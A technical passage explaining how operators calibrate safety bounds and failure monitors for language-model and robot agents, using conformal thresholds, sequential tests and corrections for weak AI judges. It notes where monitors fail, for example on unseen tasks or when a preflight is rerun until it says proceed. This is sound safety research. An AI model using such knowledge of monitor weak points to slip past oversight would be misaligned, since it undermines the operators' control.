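Suppose an operator stops after 100 safe draws. The first failure, at draw *T*, could come at draw 101 or draw one million. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. The same problem arises in medical research when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Treating *T* as 100 would make safe prompts look dangerous, and dropping these prompts would leave only the ones that failed early.

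Davidov and colleagues avoid both errors by noting that calibration doesn't need the exact value of *T*. To check a proposed bound of 160, an operator only needs to know whether an unsafe answer appeared in the first 159 draws. They therefore select calibration prompts at random and sample only those, each up to a preset limit. Each selected prompt gets a weight of 1/π, where π was its probability of selection.

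For example, suppose there are 1,000 calibration prompts. The model proposes a bound of 10 for 500 risky prompts and 160 for the other 500. The operator samples 80% of the risky prompts and 20% of the others, up to those limits:

| Prompts | Sampled | Unsafe before the bound | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 risky | 400 | 36 | 1.25 | 45 |
| 500 less risky | 100 | 12 | 5 | 60 |

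The weighted total is 105 out of 1,000, so the estimated miss rate is 10.5%. This exceeds the permitted 10%, so the operator must use slightly lower bounds. The procedure uses at most 20,000 draws, compared with 85,000 if the operator sampled every prompt to its limit.

In general, the model predicts several quantiles of *T* for each prompt, which give a series of bounds from cautious to bold. The calibration picks the boldest quantile level at which the estimated miss rate is at most 10%, provided the rate is also at most 10% at every more cautious level.

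Large weights make the estimate unstable because a few prompts then stand for many others. Davidov and colleagues choose the selection probabilities that minimise the average weight within the sampling budget. These are proportional to one over the square root of each prompt's limit, unless that would put any probability above 1. In the example, the less risky prompts have a limit 16 times as high as the riskier ones, so their selection probability is a quarter as large. Sampling all prompts with equal probability for the same number of draws would raise the average weight from 3.1 to 4.25.

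The operator must set the limits and probabilities before seeing any answers. If the operator extended the sampling on a prompt because its early answers looked suspicious, the weights would be wrong.

#### What the guarantee promises

With *n* calibration prompts and a permitted miss rate α, the coverage is at least

1 − α − √((2γ² + 5) · ln(1/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ over the data. Here γ is a cap on the weights. It equals the highest permitted limit divided by the average budget per prompt, or 1 if that is larger.

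The formula holds for any language model, however poor the predicted quantiles are, but it needs a lot of data. With about 20,000 calibration prompts, a 90% target and 95% confidence, it guarantees 87% coverage if γ is 1 but only 72% if γ is 10. With 99 prompts, it guarantees only 44% even in the best case. Actual coverage can be much closer to the target because the formula allows for the worst case.

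#### The Llama experiment

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,442 sentences cut in half. Llama 3.2 1B, a small older model, completed the first halves, and an automatic classifier labelled a completion unsafe if its toxicity score was above 0.5. They used half of the prompts to train the model that predicts *T*, 10% for validation, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing. The experiment took about 30 million completions, of which about 25 million were for the training prompts, at 500 per prompt.

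They compared three ways of setting a 90% bound, repeating the calibration five times on the same split. The uncalibrated predictions gave unnecessarily low bounds, with coverage above 90%. A simple calibration that chose sampling limits without regard to the prompt had coverage below 90% at small budgets, and its results varied a lot. The optimised method's coverage stayed close to 90% at every budget, with little variation. Its bounds rose as the budget grew and were higher than the uncalibrated ones.

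An operator can't convert these bounds into a failure probability for one prompt. If 90% of prompts never fail and 10% fail on every draw, a bound of 11 for every prompt has exactly 90% coverage, although each prompt's failure probability is either 0 or 1, not near 1%. Davidov and colleagues also warn against expecting 90% coverage among prompts selected for especially low or high bounds. That limits the most obvious use of the bounds, skipping further checks on prompts with high ones.

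## How are stopping thresholds calibrated, and do they hold on real agents?

An operator can set a stopping threshold without knowing any prompt's failure probability, by choosing a cut-off that would have stopped most of the past runs that failed, or let most of those that succeeded continue. With the rank argument behind conformal bands, the operator can then use these past runs to bound the error rate on future ones. The same argument works for monitors that score a run at every step, but error rates for robots on unfamiliar tasks have often exceeded the bounds.

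### A cut-off for the preflight

Suppose an operator has records of 40 past prompts whose full run failed, each with a preflight of eight draws, and wants to halt at least 90% of future prompts that would fail. The operator sorts the 40 prompts by number of failed draws and uses the fourth-smallest count as the cut-off. The system halts any new prompt with at least that many failed draws.

If the next failing prompt is exchangeable with the 40 past ones and there are no ties, its rank among all 41 is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 41, as in the proof for conformal bands. It is missed only if it has fewer failed draws than the past prompt with the fourth-smallest count. The probability of this is 4/41, or 9.8%. For *n* past failures and a permitted miss rate α, the cut-off is the *k*-th smallest count, where *k* is α(n + 1) rounded down.

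The 9.8% is an average over possible sets of past cases, as with conformal bands. If no counts are tied, 42% of sets of 40 failures give a cut-off that misses more than 10% of future failures. Using the smallest count as the cut-off instead of the fourth-smallest reduces that share to 1.5%, but the system then halts more prompts.

Ties are unavoidable among 40 prompts because eight draws allow only nine possible counts. Suppose two of the prompts had no failed draws, five had one, eight had two and the rest had more. The fourth-smallest count is one, so the system halts every prompt with at least one failed draw. It misses only prompts with no failed draws, which make up 5% of the failures on record. This is stricter than the operator asked for, but a cut-off of two would have missed 17.5%.

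The operator can get a finer rule by breaking ties with the average score of the draws, listing prompts with higher averages first. The fourth prompt is then the one with the second-highest average among the five with one failed draw. If that average is 0.76, the system halts a new prompt with one failed draw only if its average is 0.76 or lower. The limit of 4/41 still holds.

With fewer than nine recorded failures, an operator can guarantee a miss rate of at most 10% only by halting every prompt, just as a 90% band based on fewer than nine past cases has to cover the whole scale. If 5% of full runs fail, the operator needs about 180 of them to collect nine failures.

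The cut-off can also be zero, which again means halting every prompt. This happens with the 400 invented past cases in the previous section. Of the 49 full runs that failed, 12 had no failed draws. For a 10% miss rate, *k* is 5, and the fifth-smallest count of failed draws is zero. Because 12 of the counts are zero, the cut-off rises to one only if the operator accepts a miss rate of 26%. Alternatively, the operator could rank the preflights with no failed draws by average score, or find a sampling model that fails on the same prompts as the deployed one.

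### Missed failures or false alarms

The same method can limit false alarms, or halts of runs that would have succeeded, if the operator calibrates on past successes instead of failures. In the example, 351 full runs succeeded. To limit false alarms to 10%, the operator takes the 317th-smallest count of failed draws among those runs, because 317 is 352 × 0.9 rounded up. That count is two, so the system halts only prompts with three or more failed draws.

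Applying three possible cut-offs to the 400 cases shows how different the results can be:

| Halt at | Failures missed | Good runs halted | Share of halts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failed draw | 12 of 49 (24%) | 123 of 351 (35%) | 23% |
| 2 failed draws | 22 of 49 (45%) | 53 of 351 (15%) | 34% |
| 3 failed draws | 30 of 49 (61%) | 21 of 351 (6%) | 48% |

A system that meets its guarantee of at most 10% false alarms can therefore still miss most failures. An operator who mainly fears failures should cap the miss rate and accept losing some correct answers to false alarms. But most published monitors cap false alarms, partly because successful runs are easier to collect than failed ones. Römer, Kobras and colleagues, in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, point out that producing failures on purpose could endanger the robot and its surroundings.

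### Watching a run at every step

Many monitors give a running agent a new failure score after every step and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Suppose a run has 20 steps, and the operator sets each step's threshold so that 95% of successful runs stay below it. If the steps are independent, the chance that a successful run stays below all 20 thresholds is

0.95²⁰ = 35.8%

If a successful run is checked 20 times, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 64% chance of raising at least one. The real figure is likely to be lower because neighbouring scores are usually similar, but limiting each check to 5% doesn't guarantee any limit on the share of successful runs that raise a false alarm.

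The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error among the steps. If each step has a false-alarm rate of at most 0.25%, the total false-alarm rate over 20 steps is at most 5%, whether or not the steps are independent. A conformal threshold with a 0.25% error needs at least 399 successful runs. The correction is also stricter than necessary when scores at different steps are strongly correlated. In the extreme case where a run is either above all its thresholds or below all of them, the total false-alarm rate is only 0.25%, not the permitted 5%.

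Another method needs fewer runs. The operator records the highest failure score in each past successful run and sets a constant threshold at one of the largest of these maxima. With 39 successful runs and a 5% limit on false alarms, the threshold is the second-largest maximum. A new run raises an alarm at some step exactly when its maximum exceeds the threshold, so the usual conformal proof applies to that one number. The method needs only 19 successful runs for a 5% limit, and the runs can have different lengths.

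A constant threshold works poorly if scores normally rise during a run. Suppose successful runs average 0.10 at step 2, with a typical spread of 0.05, and 0.50 at step 18, with a spread of 0.10. The late scores might push the constant threshold to 0.70, so a very unusual score of 0.40 at step 2 would trigger no alarm.

A *functional conformal band* allows for this by measuring how unusual each score is for its step. With μₜ as the average score at step *t* and hₜ as the typical spread, each past successful run gets the nonconformity score

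max over t of (sₜ − μₜ)/hₜ

The operator finds the calibrated value *q* from these as before. The threshold at step *t* is then μₜ + q·hₜ. If *q* is 2, the threshold is 0.20 at step 2 and 0.70 at step 18. The averages and spreads should come from runs not used for calibration, so that the calibration runs are exchangeable with new ones.

In *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Markov Decision Process Trajectories*, Dietterich and Hostetler (2022) used a related method to predict an autonomous system's behaviour. They predicted a band for each run, then corrected it so that the entire run would stay inside with a stated probability. Their examples were StarCraft 2 battles and the control of invasive species.

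### Comparing thresholds on robots

Römer and colleagues compared all three kinds of threshold on three simulated and two real robot tasks, such as stacking blocks and folding a rope into a pretzel shape. Their monitor, FIPER, raises an alarm only when two scores are both high. One measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are, and the other how uncertain its next actions are. They calibrated on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each real one, and averaged the results over targets from 90% to 99%:

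| Threshold | Successful runs without an alarm | Failures caught | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold at each step | 65% | 92% | 30% of maximum run length |
| Highest score | 87% | 59% | 45% |
| Functional band | 84% | 72% | 47% |

Separate thresholds caused false alarms on 35% of successful runs, although the target rates were 1% to 10%. But they caught the most failures and caught them earliest, so Römer and colleagues chose them for their main results, while noting that the false-alarm guarantee doesn't apply to them.

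The highest-score and functional thresholds also gave too many false alarms, even though they have a guarantee. One reason is that some test runs used different objects or starting positions from the calibration runs. Römer and colleagues also used the same successful runs to train the unfamiliarity score and to calibrate its threshold. Such a score is usually lower on its training data than on new data, which would make the threshold too low. They acknowledge that their proof requires separate runs. Ten successful runs are also too few to guarantee a target above 90.9%, so the real tasks could support only the lowest of the ten targets.

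### SAFE and its successors

*SAFE* (2025) applies the functional band to vision-language-action models, which control a robot based on camera images and a written instruction. A small network computes a failure score at each step from the model's internal activity. One detector is meant to work for many tasks, including tasks not in its training data.

One of its benchmarks, LIBERO-10, has ten simulated tasks with 50 runs each. The researchers set aside three tasks as unseen, trained the detector on 60% of the runs from the other seven, and calibrated on the successful runs among the remaining 40%. This left about 75 to 120 successes for calibration, depending on the robot model. The real-robot test had 13 tasks, three of them unseen, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs per task.

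The false-alarm rate on unseen tasks was close to its target in two of the five benchmarks and above it in the other three. The *SAFE* paper attributes this to differences between the calibration tasks and the unseen ones. The researchers also used the calibration runs to choose the detector's settings, which weakens the guarantee even on familiar tasks.

The LIBERO simulator stops a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs always last the maximum time. A detector that only counted steps would therefore separate failures from successes perfectly. To prevent this, the researchers compared runs on each task only up to the length of the shortest run on that task when measuring how well the scores separated failures from successes.

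In 2026, several research groups kept the functional band in their monitors and tried to improve the scores or the calibration data. *SAFE* labels every step of a failed run as a failure, but *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to find the most suspicious moments in the run. The paper reports balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged) for false-alarm targets of 15% to 25%. On unseen LIBERO tasks, the detector scored 83.4% with one robot model and 89.2% with another, compared with 77.5% and 80.1% for the better of two versions of *SAFE*.

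On unseen tasks in a different simulator, balanced accuracy was 71.3%. We can't tell from this whether the false-alarm target held, because it could mean 20% false alarms and 63% of failures caught, or 40% false alarms and 83% caught. *FailureSpot* (2026) also calibrates its band on successful runs from familiar tasks, so it makes the same assumption about new ones.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with extra objects or reworded instructions to both the training and the calibration data. Their detector separated failures from successes better than *SAFE* in all four combinations of robot model and setting. They also report F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught. On a real robot with the model π₀, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54. But predicting failure on every run would have scored 0.73, because most runs failed,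 so a detector that scores better than *SAFE* isn't necessarily a useful monitor.

### A sequential test for agent monitors

A monitor can also report a probability of success at each step. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) train each prediction partly on the next step's prediction, so that information from late in a run improves the early estimates. In tests on several robot models, this gave a lower squared error than training every prediction directly on the final outcome.

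Accurate probabilities don't limit the false alarm rate, which is the share of successful runs that a monitor stops. Suppose a monitor estimates probabilities correctly and stops a run whenever the run's chance of success falls below 40%. Up to 40% of the runs it stops would have succeeded, but the false alarm rate depends on how many successful runs would fall below 40% at some point, and runs with more steps have more chances to do so.

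Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, turn a monitor's scores into a test that limits false alarms over the whole run. After each step, they compare how likely the scores so far would be in a failing run and in a successful one:

Mₜ = P(scores so far | run fails) / P(scores so far | run succeeds)

We can estimate this ratio with a classifier trained on past runs, by multiplying its predicted odds that the current run fails by the overall odds of success. If 20% of all runs fail and the classifier gives the current run an 80% chance of failing, both odds are 4 to 1, so the ratio is 4 × 4 = 16.

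If the ratio were exact, its average over successful runs would be 1 at every step. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a successful run's ratio ever reached 1/α would then be at most α. To keep the false-alarm rate to at most 5%, the monitor would stop a run when its ratio reached 20, and this threshold would need no calibration.

Since the classifier only estimates the ratio, Sadhuka and colleagues calibrate the threshold on separate successful runs. They record the highest ratio in each run and choose a rank that keeps the false-alarm rate below its limit with high confidence, as in the beta correction for conformal bands. In their experiments they divide the total permitted error α into a false-alarm limit of 0.9α and a 0.1α chance that the limit fails. A total of 10% then takes at least 49 successful runs, and 5% takes 116. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and the monitor never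 stops anything. (The operator can limit missed failures instead by swapping failing and successful runs throughout.)

They tested the method on six sets of mathematics and general questions with three agents, using 20% of the runs for calibration and 80% for testing. The false-alarm rate stayed within its target on every dataset. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents, the results for a 40% target were:

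| Stopping rule | Good runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's own probability of success | 60% | 84% |
| Ratio with a randomised version of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Monitor's score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| Ratio with a calibrated threshold (E-valuator) | 31% | 78% |

Calibration controlled the false alarms, and the ratio made the test much better at catching failures. A monitor with recalibrated probabilities also exceeded some of its false-alarm targets. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping runs early with E-valuator preserved 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. The other calibrated and uncalibrated rules used more than 98% of the tokens to reach similar accuracy.

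These tests split each dataset at random, so the calibration and test runs were exchangeable by design. They show that the method works under its assumptions, but not how it performs when users start asking different kinds of questions.

### Stopping language-model agents early

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, try to save computing power by stopping agents that are likely to fail. They place a check, or gate, after each of an agent's first six rounds of interaction. At each gate, a simple classifier predicts the risk of failure from the language model's internal activity and stops the run if the risk is too high.

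A successful run has to pass every gate. If two gates each let 98% of successful runs through, the share that passes both can be anywhere from 96% to 98%, depending on how many of the same runs they both stop. Giving all six gates the same strict limit is safe but wasteful, because some rounds provide much better evidence than others.

Ruan and colleagues therefore search 46,656 combinations of limits. They set each gate's threshold on one group of tasks, choose the combination that saves the most tokens on a second group, and test it on a third. When choosing, they require the share of successful runs that survive to be two percentage points above the target, to allow for luck in the selection.

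The experiments covered three small models in two environments, a crafting game and a simulated online shop, with 800 runs for each pairing of model and environment. With a target of keeping 90% of successful runs, the combinations of limits found by search saved 25% to 60% of generated tokens. The best single gate saved 3% to 40%, and equal limits at every gate saved at most 8%. With a 95% target, the combinations found by search saved 14% to 45%.

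The agent's internal activity gave an earlier warning than its behaviour. Classifiers given only the agent's outputs and error messages were barely better than chance in the first round. They became useful around the third or fourth round, but by then more than a third of the runs had ended.

The share of successful runs kept was within one standard deviation of its target in all 24 combinations of model, environment and target. This is encouraging, but an average slightly below the target would also pass. To get a guarantee, Ruan and colleagues fix the set of gates and then count how many successful runs it keeps in new data. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound computed from that count is valid however many combinations of gates they searched.

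The guarantee needs many successful runs, because it can be no stronger than the bound for zero failures, where a failure means stopping a run that would have succeeded. Even if the gates stop none of the successful runs in the sample, certifying with 95% confidence that at least 98% of successful runs survive takes 149 of them, and raising the survival rate to 99% takes 299.

### Controlling two error rates at once

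An operator may want to limit both false alarms and missed failures. *Learn-then-Test*, a method by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, first assumes that a proposed threshold breaks at least one limit. It accepts the threshold only if the calibration data give strong evidence against that assumption.

Suppose an operator has records of 80 successful runs and 100 failed ones, and wants a threshold that raises an alarm on at most 20% of successes and at least 35% of failures. At one candidate threshold, six of the successes and 55 of the failures raise an alarm. If the true false-alarm rate were 20%, the chance of six or fewer alarms among the successes would be 0.18%. If the true catch rate were 35%, the chance of catching 55 or more failures would be about 0.003%. The larger of these, 0.18%, is the p-value for the hypothesis that the threshold misses at least one of the two targets. The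 operator accepts the threshold only if this p-value is below a level set in advance.

Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. One solution is to test them in a fixed order and stop at the first one that fails. A bad threshold can then pass only if the first bad one in the order does, so the chance of passing any bad threshold is no higher than in a single test.

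With two limits, this order needs several starting points, because the lowest thresholds give too many false alarms and the highest miss too many failures. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 starting points and divides a total error of 10% equally among them, which leaves 0.25% for each. The threshold in the example would pass at that level. With seven false alarms instead of six, the chance would be 0.53% and the threshold would fail.

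If no threshold passes, the method abstains. The operator then knows before deployment that the data don't support both promises.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Podolinsky and colleagues tested this on VLA-TuG, a detector that reads the internal activity of a robot model. They trained it only on the part of each failed run before the failure, and counted a failure as caught only if the alarm came no later than the failure. An AI model labelled the failure times from video.

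The main calibration test used 2,180 simulated runs on 218 tasks, and 58% of the runs failed. The researchers repeated the experiment 14 times, using several ways of dividing the tasks into familiar and unseen ones. Some repetitions held out individual tasks, while others held out a whole skill, such as pressing buttons. Each calibration set had 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures.

The table shows how often the false-alarm rate on test runs stayed within its target. Learn-then-Test's percentages cover only the repetitions in which it accepted a threshold, and the other methods' percentages cover all 14.

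| False-alarm target | Learn-then-Test accepted | Learn-then-Test, unseen | Highest score, familiar | Highest score, unseen | Functional band, familiar | Functional band, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 14 | – | 57% | 50% | 71% | 36% |
| 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% | 14% | 64% | 29% |
| 20% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% | 21% | 79% | 21% |
| 30% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% | 0% | 71% | 7% |
| 50% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 71% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

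On familiar tasks, both Learn-then-Test targets held whenever the method accepted a threshold. At the 10% target, it accepted none. This is unsurprising because there were so few successful runs that a threshold could pass only if it caused at most one false alarm among them.

Podolinsky and colleagues argue that the other two methods can give a false sense of safety, because they always return a threshold but often miss the target. On familiar tasks, however, these misses are consistent with the methods' conformal guarantee. For the highest-score method, the guarantee applies to the average false-alarm rate across calibration sets, and individual sets often give rates above that average. The averages were 9.3% for the 10% target, 19.2% for 20% and 46.1% for 50%.

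On unseen tasks, Learn-then-Test met its false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of accepted cases. For targets of 15% and above, the highest-score method met its target in 0% to 21% of cases and the functional band in 0% to 29%. The Learn-then-Test figures exclude cases in which the detector was too weak to pass, which biases the comparison in its favour.

Learn-then-Test also benefits from producing fewer false alarms than its target allows. With a 20% target, its false-alarm rate on familiar tasks was 10.4%, which left room for an increase on unseen ones. An operator could get a similar effect by setting a lower target for a simpler method. On unseen tasks, the highest-score method with a 15% target had a 25.8% false-alarm rate and caught 50.7% of failures in time, close to the 24.5% and 50.6% for Learn-then-Test with a 30% target.

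Controlling both error rates has another advantage, which is a lower limit on the share of alarms that are right. If a share π of runs fail, at least β of the failures raise an alarm, and at most α of the successes do, that share is at least

πβ/(πβ + (1 − π)α)

With the 20% false-alarm target, Learn-then-Test could guarantee a catch rate of 35%. Since 58% of runs failed, at least 71% of alarms should be right. If only 5% of runs failed, that minimum would fall to 8%. An operator therefore can't apply the 71% figure to a more reliable robot, even if the false-alarm and catch rates stay the same.

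The misses on unseen tasks are more serious than those on familiar ones because the average error rates also exceeded their targets. With a 30% target, the highest-score method gave false alarms on 56.9% of successful runs, and the functional band on 54.1%. The exact percentages are uncertain because the repetitions shared some unseen tasks, but the gap is far too large to result from unlucky calibration sets and shows that the unseen tasks broke the exchangeability assumption.

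Unfamiliar tasks also made the detector itself worse. With the 20% target, Learn-then-Test's false-alarm rate rose from 10.4% on familiar tasks to 15.5% on unseen ones, while the share of failures it caught in time fell from 58.1% to 37.0%. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss even more failures. More calibration runs on the familiar tasks would only make the threshold more accurate for those tasks.

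## What if the sampled or past runs differ from the next one?

VLA-TuG, the robot monitor, gave more false alarms on unseen tasks because its calibration runs no longer resembled the runs it was monitoring. Other problems with the data behind a preflight are harder to notice. The sampled runs may come from a weaker model, the checker may reject good answers, several runs may fail for the same reason, and the log may omit prompts that the system refused. The model or its users may also change. Collecting more of the same kind of data rarely fixes these errors.

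### Draws from a cheaper model

Suppose that on one prompt the cheap sampling model fails 25% of the time and the deployed model 10%. The halt rate estimates the 25%. If *p* is the cheap model's failure probability, the average squared error of the halt rate as an estimate for the deployed model is

(difference between the models)² + p(1 − p)/n

The typical error, the square root of this, is 21 percentage points with eight draws and 15 points with 800. More draws shrink only the second term, so the error never falls below the 15-point difference between the models. An operator who sees 200 failures in 800 draws gets a Wilson interval of 22% to 28%, which looks precise but excludes the right answer.

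Conformal calibration can account for this difference because it uses the outcomes of full runs. For each of 99 past cases, the operator subtracts the draws' average score from the full run's score. Suppose the fifth-smallest difference is −0.04 and the 95th-smallest is 0.22. By the usual rank argument, the next difference has a 90% chance of falling between these values. The draws in the running example average 0.68, so the 90% band for the full run is 0.64 to 0.90. Its centre is 0.09 above the draws' average because the deployed model usually scores higher.

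The difference between the sampling model and the deployed model can vary from case to case, but its distribution has to stay the same. If the operator switches to a sampling model that scores 0.05 higher, every band moves up by 0.05 although the deployed model hasn't changed. The operator can then reuse the old cases only by repeating their draws with the new sampling model. Calibration also can't supply information that the draws lack, so if the sampling model fails on different prompts from the deployed model, the band has the right coverage but is wide.

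### When the checker is wrong

A checker has a *true alarm rate*, the share of bad answers that it rejects, and a *false alarm rate*, the share of good answers that it rejects. Call them *t* and *f*. If a share *p* of answers is bad, the share that the checker rejects is

r = t·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose *t* is 70% and *f* is 20%. The checker's balanced accuracy is then 75%, about the same as Director-AI's default checker. If 100 of 1,000 answers are bad, it rejects 70 bad answers and 180 good ones, so the observed failure rate is 25% when the true rate is 10%. Even a prompt that never fails would get a warning or a refusal in half of eight-draw preflights.

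The halt rate can overestimate or underestimate the share of bad answers, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. With these rates, it is too high on average when fewer than 40% of answers are bad and too low when more than 40% are. If 70% are bad, the checker rejects only 55% of all answers on average.

Solving the equation for *p* gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes for failure rates as

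p = (r − f)/(t − f)

In the running example, this lowers the estimate from 25% to 10%. But dividing by *t* − *f*, which is 0.5 here, doubles the width of the interval. The Wilson limits of 7% and 59% become −26% and 78%, and since a rate can't be negative, the interval is 0 to 78%. If the checker had rejected only one of the eight draws, the corrected estimate would be −15%.

The operator also has to estimate *t* and *f* from answers that people have labelled. With *m*₁ bad and *m*₀ good answers in that set, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

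[r(1 − r)/n + p²·t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀]/(t − f)²

With eight draws and 50 labelled answers of each kind, the standard deviation is 32 percentage points, compared with 15 for the raw halt rate. About 90% of the variance comes from the eight draws, so more labels would hardly help. The labels matter more in a large evaluation. In one example from Lee, Zeng and colleagues, an AI judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Even with unlimited verdicts from that judge, getting an interval narrower than ten points can require about 200 labelled answers.

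Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of right and wrong answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that these error rates can also depend on which model wrote the answer. On biology questions, one judge had a *t* − *f* of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Using the error rates measured on one model's answers for both models can lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model is better.

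This is a problem for an operator who measures the checker's errors on the cheap model's draws. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects 20% of the cheap model's good answers but only 10% of the deployed model's. If the deployed model fails 10% of the time, the checker rejects 16% of its answers, and using the cheap model's error rates in the formula gives a failure rate of −8%.

### Prediction-powered inference

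*Prediction-powered inference* combines many automatic verdicts with a few human labels and doesn't need the checker's error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed that it gives valid confidence intervals however poor the automatic verdicts are. With 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the estimate is

λ · (average verdict on unlabelled runs) + average of (human label − λ · verdict) on labelled runs

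Suppose the checker rejects 250 of 1,000 unlabelled full runs. People grade another 100 runs, chosen at random, and find ten failures. The checker rejects 27 of those 100. With λ = 1, the estimate is 25% + 10% − 27%, or 8%. For any fixed λ, the checker's bias cancels on average because the estimate adds it once and subtracts it once.

The standard error depends on the weight λ. With the error rates above, it is 4.5 percentage points at λ = 1, worse than the 3.0 points from the 100 human labels alone, and 2.8 points at λ = 0.2. *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ from the data to avoid making the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. Because the checker is so weak, the 1,000 extra verdicts improve precision here only about as much as 12 more human labels would.

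Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge isn't worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is below 0.2. In this example it is 0.12. At 0.4, the correction would be about as good as having 1.5 times as many human labels. He recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, and the 15-result minimum in evalstats applies to these labels too. For a single preflight, having someone read all eight draws is simpler.

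Many researchers instead check that an AI judge agrees well with people, then run statistical tests on its raw scores. Arawjo's simulations show that good agreement doesn't prevent false positives. For ratings from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, and their rate returned to the intended 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For pass/fail verdicts, closer agreement did reduce false positives, but the rate was still about 37% when Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81. This is probably because a judge with a steady bias and little random error agrees closely with people, but the lack of noise makes its bias look like a real difference.

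He also gives an example in which six AI judges scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their scores were averaged. On a sample of 120 essays, the averages had "substantial" agreement with human graders by the usual standard. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but human scores for all the essays did not (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated essays on one topic and underrated essays on another. With the correction, the difference between topics was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Across 300 random samples of essays for people to grade, the corrected test gave a false positive 5% of the time.

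Conformal calibration has the same problem. If the checker scores the past full runs, the band covers the checker's next score, not the real quality of the answer. The operator can fix this by having people grade those runs instead. The checker can still score the draws, because calibration then accounts for its usual errors along with those of the cheap model.

### Draws that fail together

Suppose an agent looks up a web page and stores a copy for the rest of the session. In 25% of sessions the page is faulty and every draw fails, and in the others every draw passes. The long-run failure probability is 25%, but 75% of eight-draw preflights have no failures, compared with 10% if the draws were independent. Eight clean draws from one session therefore count as only one independent observation, and the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 95%, not 31%.

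Usually the draws are only partly dependent. If the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of the halt rate is

p(1 − p)/n · (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, eight draws give as much information as 2.6 independent ones, and no number of draws gives more than 3.3. The operator can reduce the dependence by starting each draw in a fresh session, turning off stored answers and spreading the draws over time. The operator can measure it by repeating preflights on the same prompt in separate sessions. If the prompt fails 25% of the time and the draws are independent, the halt rates of eight-draw preflights should have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. A standard deviation of 27 points would imply a correlation of about 0.3.

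Dependence between draws is sometimes harmless. If the full run will use the same stored page, the eight draws predict its outcome very well, even though they are poor evidence about the prompt's failure rate in other sessions. Conformal calibration remains valid if past preflights had the same kind of dependence, because it treats each prompt and all its draws as one case.

Replaying fixed seeds is the extreme form of dependence, because each replay repeats the same results. An operator who replays the running example ten times and counts 20 failures in 80 draws would get an interval of 17% to 35%, but the eight distinct draws still support only 7% to 59%. The one statistical benefit of fixed seeds is that a user can't keep repeating the preflight until it happens to return "proceed".

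### A log without the halted runs

ANULUM advises operators to calibrate a conformal threshold on past records once the preflight has been in production long enough, but those records contain no outcomes for halted prompts.

Suppose the preflight halts 200 of 1,000 prompts. Of the 800 that run in full, 40 fail, and 120 of the halted prompts would have failed. The failure rate in the log is 5%, but it would have been 16% without the preflight. A band calibrated on the log might cover 90% of runs on allowed prompts but only 50% on halted ones, or 82% overall. The log is still valid for future prompts that the same rule allows, but it is misleading for an operator who wants to relax the rule or find out how many halts were mistaken.

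The bias can also make a rule too strict. Suppose the system halts at four failed draws, and the operator wants a new cut-off that misses at most 10% of failures. With all 160 failures, the cut-off would be the 16th-smallest number of failed draws. The log contains only the 40 failures with the fewest failed draws, so the same method gives the fourth-smallest. That cut-off misses about 2% of failures and halts many more good prompts. The next log then contains even fewer failures, and after a few rounds the system may halt every prompt. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses this kind of feedback, in which earlier data change which cases come next.

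Letting a random share of halted prompts run anyway solves this. If the share is 10%, each of these runs counts ten times, once for itself and nine times for similar prompts that stayed halted. In the example, about 20 halted prompts run and 12 of them fail, so the weighted count of failures is 40 + 12 × 10 = 160, which is the correct total.

The price is the extra failures that the operator allows:

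| Share of halted prompts that run | Expected extra failures | Standard error of the estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 4.8 points |
| 10% | 12 | 3.3 points |
| 20% | 24 | 2.2 points |
| 50% | 60 | 1.1 points |

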